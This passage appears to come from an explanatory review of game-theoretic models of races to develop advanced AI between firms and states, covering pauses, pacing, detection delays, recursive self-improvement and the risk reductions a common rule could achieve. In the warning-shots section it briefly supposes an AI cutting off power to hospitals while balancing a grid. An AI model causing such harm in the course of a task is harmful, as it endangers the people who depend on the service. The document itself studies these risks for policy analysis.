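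"Against racing to AGI" argues that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. It does not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race against China could prompt China to start racing.

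A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), is more pessimistic. In its model, a game played once between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

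### A moratorium when one state is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each race or pause, and allows one to be ahead of the other. Pausing creates no risk of catastrophe. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's score but creates a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A logit contest success function converts the gap in scores into each state's chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

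The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows which outcomes are stable at different values of C when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1).

| Leader's head start | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
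| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, so C is 2. If they are level, they are in an assurance game and could agree to pause. If one is ahead by 0.1, the laggard can overtake a pausing leader by racing, so both race. If the lead is 0.2, the leader pauses because it would still have a 62% chance of winning, and the laggard races for the remaining 38%. An agreement between unequal states would have to give the laggard a reason to pause.

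A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier. For level states, reducing the prize W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the value of C at which a joint pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8.

The 15% risk is more a judgement than a measurement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases it on surveys in which the median estimate of extinction risk is about 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the share of researchers who are worried is not a probability of disaster. The assumed risk greatly affects the C that level states would need for a joint pause to be stable. They would need 2.9 if racing carried a 5% risk and added 0.05 to a state's score, but only 0.6 if it carried a 30% risk and added 0.30.

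The paper expresses optimism that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful. It cites opinion polls, open letters by researchers, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but weak evidence of what the people who would have to order a pause think. Rendall and colleagues quote a September 2026 news report in which President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

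### How far apart are the estimates?

In the models above, both racers hold the same view of the danger, but real estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 80% for Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, 46% for Paul Christiano, 20% for the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% for Dario Amodei. It warns that these people often had different outcomes and time periods in mind.

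Surveys that ask everyone the same question also find wide disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50%, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

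AI company leaders tend to express alarm without putting a number on the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His statement does not show whether he would race against a rival that had paused.

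These figures concern AI in general, not one company's decision to race, so none of them is an estimate of q. But they show that reasonable people could disagree about which game they are in. At an enmity of 0.4, the dividing line is a q of 20%. The median researcher's 5% is well below that line, Amodei's range spans it, and Hendrycks's figure is far above it.

How much an agreement seems to help also depends on which estimate of the danger is used. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing one, but by only 21 points if the chance is 25%.

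More expertise might not settle the matter. Polborn recounts how physicists on the Manhattan Project disagreed about whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe was convinced it could not, while Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that the chance was about 10%. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was prepared to continue if the calculated risk was below three in a million. Polborn calls this precision a fantasy, because the main danger was that the physicists were using the wrong model. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with 2.5 times the predicted force because its designers had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel.

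### One optimist can be enough

Suppose one of two equal racers, the optimist, puts q at 10% and p at 15%, while its worried rival puts them at 25% and 30%. Enmity is still 0.4. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The worried racer would pause if the optimist did, but against a racing optimist it expects 0.56 from racing and 0.45 from pausing. Both therefore race, although both would prefer a joint pause, which each values at 0.80. If the worried racer instead put q at 30% and p at 50%, it would pause and the optimist would race alone.

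A worried racer may keep racing even if its rival is not an optimist, because it may be unsure what the rival believes. Pausing raises its payoff by 0.05 if the rival also pauses and lowers it by 0.11 if the rival races, so it pauses only if it is at least 69% sure that the rival will. Doubts about whether the rival is rational can have the same effect.

With more racers, it becomes more likely that at least one is too optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each member has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is

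1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of members. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One member acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four members the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest estimate decides what happens.

This is the unilateralist's curse, and it arises even though everyone in the model wants what is best for the group. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might be used to make an enormously powerful bomb. He vowed to tell nobody, but after the war began he feared that Germany was building one and told his colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

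In the basic curse, cautious members can't stop the person who acts, but they have no reason to copy that person. In a race that is an assurance game, they do, so one optimist can make everyone reckless. But the formula probably overstates the danger that extra companies add, because it assumes that members make independent errors. AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they probably share some mistakes.

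Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their evidence, or that each allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. In one of their examples, a member should act only if it estimates the value of acting at more than 0.54 in a group of two, or more than 1 in a group of four. If nobody else wants to act, a member's own estimate is probably too high. This reasoning is harder to apply in a race, because a company may suspect that its rivals are exaggerating the danger to slow it down. Agreements that need everyone's consent have the opposite weakness, because the party that values the agreement least can block it.

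Differences in what racers stand to gain can have a similar effect. In Polborn's model, the player that values winning most sets the limit on everyone's safety. In the earlier example with two players and a decisiveness of 3, the risk of catastrophe was 7% when both valued winning at 0.1. If one of them instead values it at 0.5, the risk rises to 23%, the same as if both did.

The same logic applies if the players differ in their beliefs. Compton's first reaction to the atmospheric risk was that accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking any chance of ending humanity. In Polborn's model, even a player with that view could not reduce the danger by holding back while its rival went ahead. If the players' accidents were partly independent of each other, its restraint would at least remove its own share of the risk.

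## When would rivals slow down or stop without being forced to?

In Gan's model, labs choose their speed only once. They would all gain from a slower common pace, but a voluntary pledge would not hold because each lab would then gain by speeding up again. When a race unfolds over time, racers have another reason to hold back, because rivals can see what they do and respond, for example by resuming the race. Fudenberg and Koh work out when the threat of such a response is enough to restrain profit-seeking firms without government enforcement.

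### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Suppose one firm has stopped and the other earns a profit of π a year. If the second firm stops too, it earns π forever, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of r. If it continues for a short time dt, its profit grows by a fraction k·dt, but there is a probability of λ·dt that a catastrophe wipes out everything. The profit it earns in the meantime exactly offsets the delay to its later profits. The net change in value is therefore

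(k − λ)·dt × π/r

The firm continues while k, its proportional gain from advancing, is greater than the hazard rate λ. It stops when the two are equal.

Two firms that are level will not go past this threshold either, provided each can see immediately when the other stops. If one stops at the threshold, the second no longer faces an advancing rival, so it stops too. The first firm expects this and prefers stopping to continuing, which would mean more danger and a rival that was still advancing. The same argument applies to more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and stop too.

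The risk of catastrophe can still be high by the time firms reach the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm's own progress raises the prize by 30% a year, and pulling ahead of a level rival adds another 50% a year by winning a larger share. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40% a year (all these growth rates are continuous). The firms reach the threshold after 3.5 years, when the hazard rate is 0.8 a year and the cumulative chance of a catastrophe is 78%. They would earn the most in total by stopping after one year, at a risk of 22%, since equal progress leaves their shares unchanged. Seeing each other stop keeps the firms from racing forever, but they stop later than this because each ignores the profit it takes from the other.

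### Slow detection and suspicion

Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues.

In the main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25% a year, the discount rate is 10%, and the hazard rate of catastrophe is 1 a year. The hazard exceeds the gain from advancing, so both firms would like to stop immediately. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, while racing until a catastrophe is worth only 1.18 years. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if the average detection delay exceeds 15 years, as is stopping together. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually. Each would rather stop second, because the second to stop gains a small lead, so they may keep racing past the point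 where both would like to stop. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

A fifteen-year limit is long for a race that would end in catastrophe after one year on average. The danger is greater if each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. If the chance that the rival is rational is low, both firms race until a catastrophe in every equilibrium. If it is intermediate, rational firms may either stop immediately or never stop. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The upper limit on the probability that they do is inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling the odds cuts the limit to a quarter.

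Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. The table gives a rational firm's expected payoff, in years of current profit, when it thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. The figures come from the paper's formulas.

| Average delay | Stop on an agreed date | Keep racing until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
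| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If it takes three years for a firm to get proof that its rival has stopped, the firm does best to stop on the agreed date, provided a rational rival would do the same, because waiting for proof would add too much danger. If it takes one year, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof. But then neither stops, because going first would leave a firm worse off than never stopping. If it takes six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make stopping worthwhile.

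In this example, the setback occurs only if the rival has between about a 7% and 12% chance of being rational. Above that range, faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile before it undermines the agreed date. These percentages are low because racing is almost worthless here and a successful stop is worth a great deal. Cooperation at such low trust would also achieve little, since the rival would usually be irrational and cause the catastrophe anyway.

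A more serious limitation is the assumption that danger ends when the firms stop. If the danger from existing technology persists, Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm stops only when k is no greater than λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how quickly the hazard rate rises as the technology advances. A severe but constant hazard therefore does not stop the race. In the shared-prize example, that ratio is always below 0.4, while k is 0.8 for firms that are level, so they never stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology can prolong the race, because firms that already face great danger have less of a future to protect.

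### Slowing down and speeding up again

In the second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, but if they pause, the danger continues until the safety threshold catches up. This threshold represents progress in safety research and society's preparedness, and rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Two firms on the threshold can therefore avoid all danger by developing at speed g. This is pacing, the deliberate slowing of development so that safety work can keep up. Racing means developing at the maximum speed, 1.

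A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, with α larger than β. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they also face the hazard. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. Both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β).

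A firm that slows down alone gives up more than one that slows down together with its rival. The rival's progress continues to reduce the firm's profit, so the firm loses growth of (1 − g)α. But if the firm is the leader and on the threshold, slowing down removes the danger until the rival catches up. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, this is worthwhile even against a rival that never slows down. These two cutoffs divide races into three regions.

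| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium? | Range when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. If the firms are level and on the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 to each and racing 0.345, relative to current profit. If one firm is instead on the threshold and 0.1 ahead, and it slows to speed g, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Racing from the start is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing is worth 0.370 if the rival paces too after catching up, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up.

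Even firms that expect to cooperate may not pause if they are already too far ahead of safety, so a voluntary pause has to start early. With a hazard of 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, two firms that are level with each other will wait for safety to catch up only if this takes less than about 0.12 units of time, a period in which racing would raise their profits by 13%.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely because firms give up less growth by pacing. The safety discoveries that lead to risk compensation don't reduce this sacrifice. With a constant hazard of 0.9, only racing is an equilibrium when the rate of safety progress, g, is 0.05, both racing and pacing are when g is 0.5, and only pacing is when g is 0.75. But if the danger is tiny just above the threshold and grows steadily with distance from it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast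 as a racing firm.

Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to later danger. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs.

Firms can also base their choices on each other's past behaviour. Each could pace as long as the other has, and race forever after any departure. In the middle region this threat is credible, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Cooperation between firms may not be safe, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are patient enough and the hazard is moderate, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

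### Hidden capabilities

So far, each firm in the second paper can see exactly how far its rival has advanced. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a new model stays internal for a fixed time L before the firm deploys it. The model earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

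With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, under the paper's formula, joint pacing breaks down if the lag exceeds about 0.61. At that limit, a firm that cheats earns 84% more than a pacing firm would by the time its rival's response reaches the market. If the hazard is 0.7, the maximum lag is only 0.20, because cheating is less dangerous for the firm that does it. If the effective hazard is at least 1, joint pacing can hold at any lag.

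A firm may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator such as METR, which would work inside the company and report on its progress. A shorter lag never makes pacing harder in this model, whereas faster detection can backfire in their first paper. The results differ because firms in the second paper have no doubts about each other's rationality and can resume racing if a rival cheats. Being able to resume also means that a firm can start pacing without proof that its rival will.

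### When one racer is ahead

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader gives up its lead by slowing down while its rival catches up. In the simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. The leader can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but the two countries could extend a joint pause to 24 months, which would lower the risk to 7%.

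These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country safely develops AI that surpasses human experts. If the second country still has to go through the same dangerous period, the risk after a joint 24-month pause is 79%. Most of the benefit of a longer pause therefore depends on whether the second country avoids that period.

Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain that lets the leader stay ahead. The laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. A promise of money might not be credible, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard was no longer a threat. Shared technology keeps the laggard capable of returning to the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor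 too small.

### When fear of coming second overrides the danger

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the race ends when one does. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, nearly all of which goes to the winner. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D.

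Suppose I is 8, π is 80%, V is 20 and D is 100, and that the loser gets none of the prize. Going first is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12

If the rival goes first, the state's expected payoff is −20, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. The state therefore deploys, although both would get 0 if neither did. Tan calls this the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe makes it larger.

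| Cost of a catastrophe to each state | V at which a state deploys | V at which deployment is worthwhile for that state | V at which it is worthwhile for both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 300 | 10 | 85 | 160 |

The danger can even speed up deployment if each state thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a state believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D at 100, it would deploy even a system with no value, because it expects to lose 28 by going first and 30 by letting its rival go first.

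Tan applies the same reasoning to warning shots, disasters that are serious but not existential, such as an AI cutting off power to hospitals while balancing the grid. Tan argues that such an event would make rivals fear a catastrophe more without changing the advantage of going first. So, contrary to the common expectation that rivals would cooperate, the race would not slow unless the event led governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability or prize sharing. The race could speed up if each state trusted its own system more than its rival's.

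This argument considers only how a warning shot changes beliefs about how much harm a catastrophe would do. A warning shot could also reveal that the systems are less reliable than the states had thought, which does matter in Tan's model. If π falls from 80% to 50%, the value at which a state deploys rises from 10 to 16. The effect is modest, and a state would still deploy when V is 20, but a warning shot can delay deployment even without new laws.

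The effect appears stronger in Fudenberg and Koh's models. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, an accident that raised the firms' estimate of the effective hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make joint pacing possible. An estimate above 1 would make permanent racing unsustainable.

### Why the models disagree

The main difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms, unlike Tan's states, can lead a rival to hold back. If a firm in *Racing to Ruin* is certain that its rival will never stop, it keeps racing too. In the main example, racing is worth 1.18 and stopping alone is worth 0.74, and racing remains worth more however high the hazard rate is. Tan's result is therefore close to what Fudenberg and Koh find when trust is zero.

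Tan also assumes that waiting does not make deployment safer. Safety improves with research time in the model, but the state decides whether to deploy by comparing going first now with a rival going first now. Suppose instead that holding back delayed the rival long enough to raise π from 80% to 90%. The state's expected loss from coming second would then fall from 20 to 10, less than the loss of 12 from going first, so it would wait. Tan leaves it to later research to work out the value of being able to wait, although that value would help to decide whether fear of a rival outweighs the danger.

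In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader can make itself safer for a time even if its rival never cooperates, because the rival is not dangerous until it reaches the safety threshold. A high enough hazard therefore rules out permanent racing in that model. The states in Tan's model cannot gain this temporary safety, because the rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system.

Whether rivals slow down also depends on how the prize is divided. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models still earn money when they are behind, so they have something to lose in a catastrophe. In Tan's model, a state that comes second loses almost everything even if the AI is safe. If the two states shared the prize equally, neither would have any reason to rush.

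Companies that release a series of products and can see each other's releases are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Tan's model better describes two states that each believe the next system will give its owner lasting dominance. The same race could move from one situation to the other. Tan expects monitoring to calm a leader while its rival is far behind, but a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Threats to resume racing work only if there is time to carry them out, so restraint that lasted for years could fail when one side is about to win.

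## What changes if AI speeds up its own development?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's top speed of development stays the same however good its technology becomes. But AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, so a company with a better model may also build the next one faster. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. It affects how much a lead is worth, how much danger the racers face and whether slowing down helps.

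### What feedback does to a lead

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for feedback:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every month. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord concludes that the equation must stop fitting reality before then.

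Suppose a lab's capability C grows at a rate of kC^r, and two labs follow the same path three months apart. If r is 1, the leader is always ahead by the same multiple. If r is 1.5, k is 1/12 per month and each lab starts with a capability of 1, the leader is 1.3 times as capable as the laggard three months after the leader starts, 1.6 times after 12 months and 4 times after 21. The laggard is still three months behind, but capability now grows much more in three months. Ord therefore expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all race more likely.

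The length of each feedback cycle limits this effect. A lab has to build a new model before that model can help with research, and Ord shows that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the cycle time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each cycle always takes at least a month, for example, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability stays finite at any given date.

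Imitation helps the laggard, which can copy the leader's algorithms, steal the leader's models, or train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). Copying can keep the gap in months from growing. But a laggard that copies everything four months late is still four months behind, which may matter little early in the race and a great deal near the end.

### State hazard and step hazard

Speed also affects the total danger, and the effect depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability, which builds up every month the model exists. Step hazard is the danger of making a more capable model, which builds up with every gain in capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the distinction to Bostrom and compares the two to the dangers of climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up carries a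 risk and so does each stretch climbed.

Slower development adds state hazard, which accumulates over time, but leaves step hazard, which comes from each advance, unchanged. During a pause, only state hazard continues to accumulate. Delay therefore reduces the total danger only if something makes the later stages safer, such as safety research done in the extra time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this reasoning to argue that faster technological progress often makes humanity safer. They model a whole civilisation instead of a race. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Faster progress also means less time at each level of technology, so the total hazard over a given stretch of progress is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed halves the total if ζ is 0 (pure state hazard), leaves it unchanged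 if ζ is 1, and doubles it if ζ is 2. The last case would describe steps that are more dangerous when rushed.

Under pure state hazard, stopping forever at a dangerous level of technology makes a catastrophe inevitable, so survival requires reaching safer technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In one of their examples, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. In a revised version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high.

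This argument assumes that progress speeds up everywhere at once. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, safety measures improve at their own pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. An AI race looks more like the counterexample. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond. AI could speed up safety research too, but testing, legislation and public debate take time.

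### A race through the takeoff period

Gan combines self-improvement and both kinds of hazard in a race between three labs, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race covers the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab's capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during this period. Three equations describe a lab's progress, its safety knowledge and its hazard rate:

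dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

dS/dt = σy(s)

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

In the first equation, K is the lab's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on capability research. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research. The feedback comes from φ(F), which makes research with the same computing power ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the rise in F takes the last three months.

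In the second equation, S is safety knowledge, σ is how much a month of ordinary safety research adds to it, and y(s) increases with s, the share of computing power that goes to safety. At the usual share of 5%, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S. This multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. In the third equation, h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard, before safety knowledge reduces them.

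A month of delay thus adds a month of state hazard but cuts all later hazard by about 8%. The next table, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows the risk of catastrophe if capability research pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, and development then resumes along the same path. Without a pause, the risk is 75%.

| Source of the danger | Pause at the start | Pause when F reaches 0.5 |
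|---|---|---|
| Step hazard only | 39% | 51% |
| Half step, half state (Gan's assumption) | 40% | 67% |
| State hazard only | 41% | 78% |

At the start, the pause helps whatever the source of the danger, because the existing model is not very dangerous. Halfway up the scale, waiting a year with a dangerous model cancels much of the benefit, and if all the danger is state hazard, the pause makes a catastrophe more likely.

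The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, argues instead that time is most valuable late in takeoff, when stronger AI can help with safety research. Gan's baseline leaves this out by keeping σ constant. If safety research were three times as productive during the later pause, the risk in the middle row would fall from 67% to 45%. That is still above the 40% for an early pause, partly because a late pause comes after some of the danger has passed.

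### How much safety would persuade a lab to wait?

In Gan's race, each lab chooses x once and keeps its safety share at 5%. The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay by every lab would lower the cumulative hazard. A racing lab accepts the delay only if this value reaches a hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and κ is the sensitivity of the logit contest, with head starts measured in months. π is the prize's share of what all the labs together stand to gain.

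Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. To see where the hurdle comes from, suppose each lab has a business worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also receives a prize worth 3. With equal chances of winning, each lab's stake is worth 2. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%, which adds 0.05, or 2.5% of its stake. Receiving everything a month sooner adds another 0.25%, so speeding up by a month gains the lab 2.75% of its stake.

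One lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would remove. A lab therefore waits only if a one-month joint delay would lower the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5.

A common rule slows all the labs together, so none loses ground to the others, and it reflects the danger to all of them. Its hurdle is only 0.25%, so it keeps slowing development long after a racing lab would stop slowing its own.

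### What the race produces

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One of three labs slows to the common-rule share | 0.06%; its rivals 35% | 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
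| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Every lab publishes its findings at once | 0.06% on average | 69 months | 6% |

The rows for two and four labs assume that the number of labs does not change the total danger at a given pace. Extra labs therefore raise the risk only because each lab has more rivals to beat and takes a smaller share of the danger into account. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs and 10.6% with four.

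A lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, but if the prize were smaller compared with the labs' other business, a slight slowdown by one lab would lead the others to speed up.

Complete and immediate publication works as well as a common rule because each discovery moves every lab forward together, so none can get ahead. Each lab's research also adds to a shared danger that the lab bears in full. This is consistent with Bostrom's warning that openness makes races closer, because he was concerned that a developer in a close race could still pull ahead. Gan notes that real publication usually comes with a delay, omits some private research and helps foreign rivals, so much of the incentive to race would remain.

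Requiring more safety research helps less than limiting speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

### How much comes from the inputs

The first row of the table is an assumption, not a prediction. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered the figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and how hard it is to make AI safe. In the same example, a system of outside risk assessors lowers the risk to about 40%. Gan instead assigns the 40% to a 12-month pause at the start of the period and uses it to calculate σ.

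Gan also chooses the strength of the contest, κ, rather than measuring it, setting it so that racing labs choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. Since discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 points of the hurdle, the contest must account for the rest. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed after the hazard externality. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

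The fit fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A fast takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each extra month with a dangerous model adds more risk and slowing down is less worthwhile. With a nine-month takeoff, no value of κ makes devoting 50% to capability research an equilibrium, because a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better by almost stopping or by racing as fast as it could. A takeoff this short is plausible, since Gan cites forecasts with medians between 9 and 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, labs facing a nine-month takeoff devote the maximum of 95% to capability research and finish in seven months, with a 77% risk of catastrophe.

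The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past 50%. The model could then explain why labs race without including a contest.

The common rule's 6% risk depends on conditions that would be hard to meet. The rule nearly bans capability research, and labs still finish within six years only because their computing power grows about 2,900-fold in the meantime. The 6% figure also requires that no foreign rival overtakes them. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the risk is 47%.

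Labs could achieve much more in those 12 months if they moved computing power into safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a single lab that first uses all its computing power for safety research and then follows the full-speed path up to a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled after a year, the lab can follow that path with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under this plan the risk is 8%, even with safety research somewhat less productive than in the baseline. The lab's customers would lose all of its services' value over the first two years and 13% over five years.

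The plan works only if safety research is productive enough. To keep the danger below about 1% a month, the lab would have to reduce the danger from the final model 57-fold, which would take at least 17 months of research using all its computing power. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan with only a year's delay could meet this limit. Nobody has measured this productivity, so we can't tell from the models whether a year is enough.

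### How fast could automated research go?

Companies have already automated a growing share of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did on its own, with people giving only broad oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

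How much progress speeds up depends on whether extra AI labour can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues use a measure closely related to Ord's r. As with r, progress accelerates when the measure is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, the measure stayed in this range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

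Several bottlenecks could prevent such an acceleration. If experiments need more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not produce it. Training data may run short, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Gan's 18 months is therefore plausible, but takeoff could also be much faster or slower.

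### How long do leads last?

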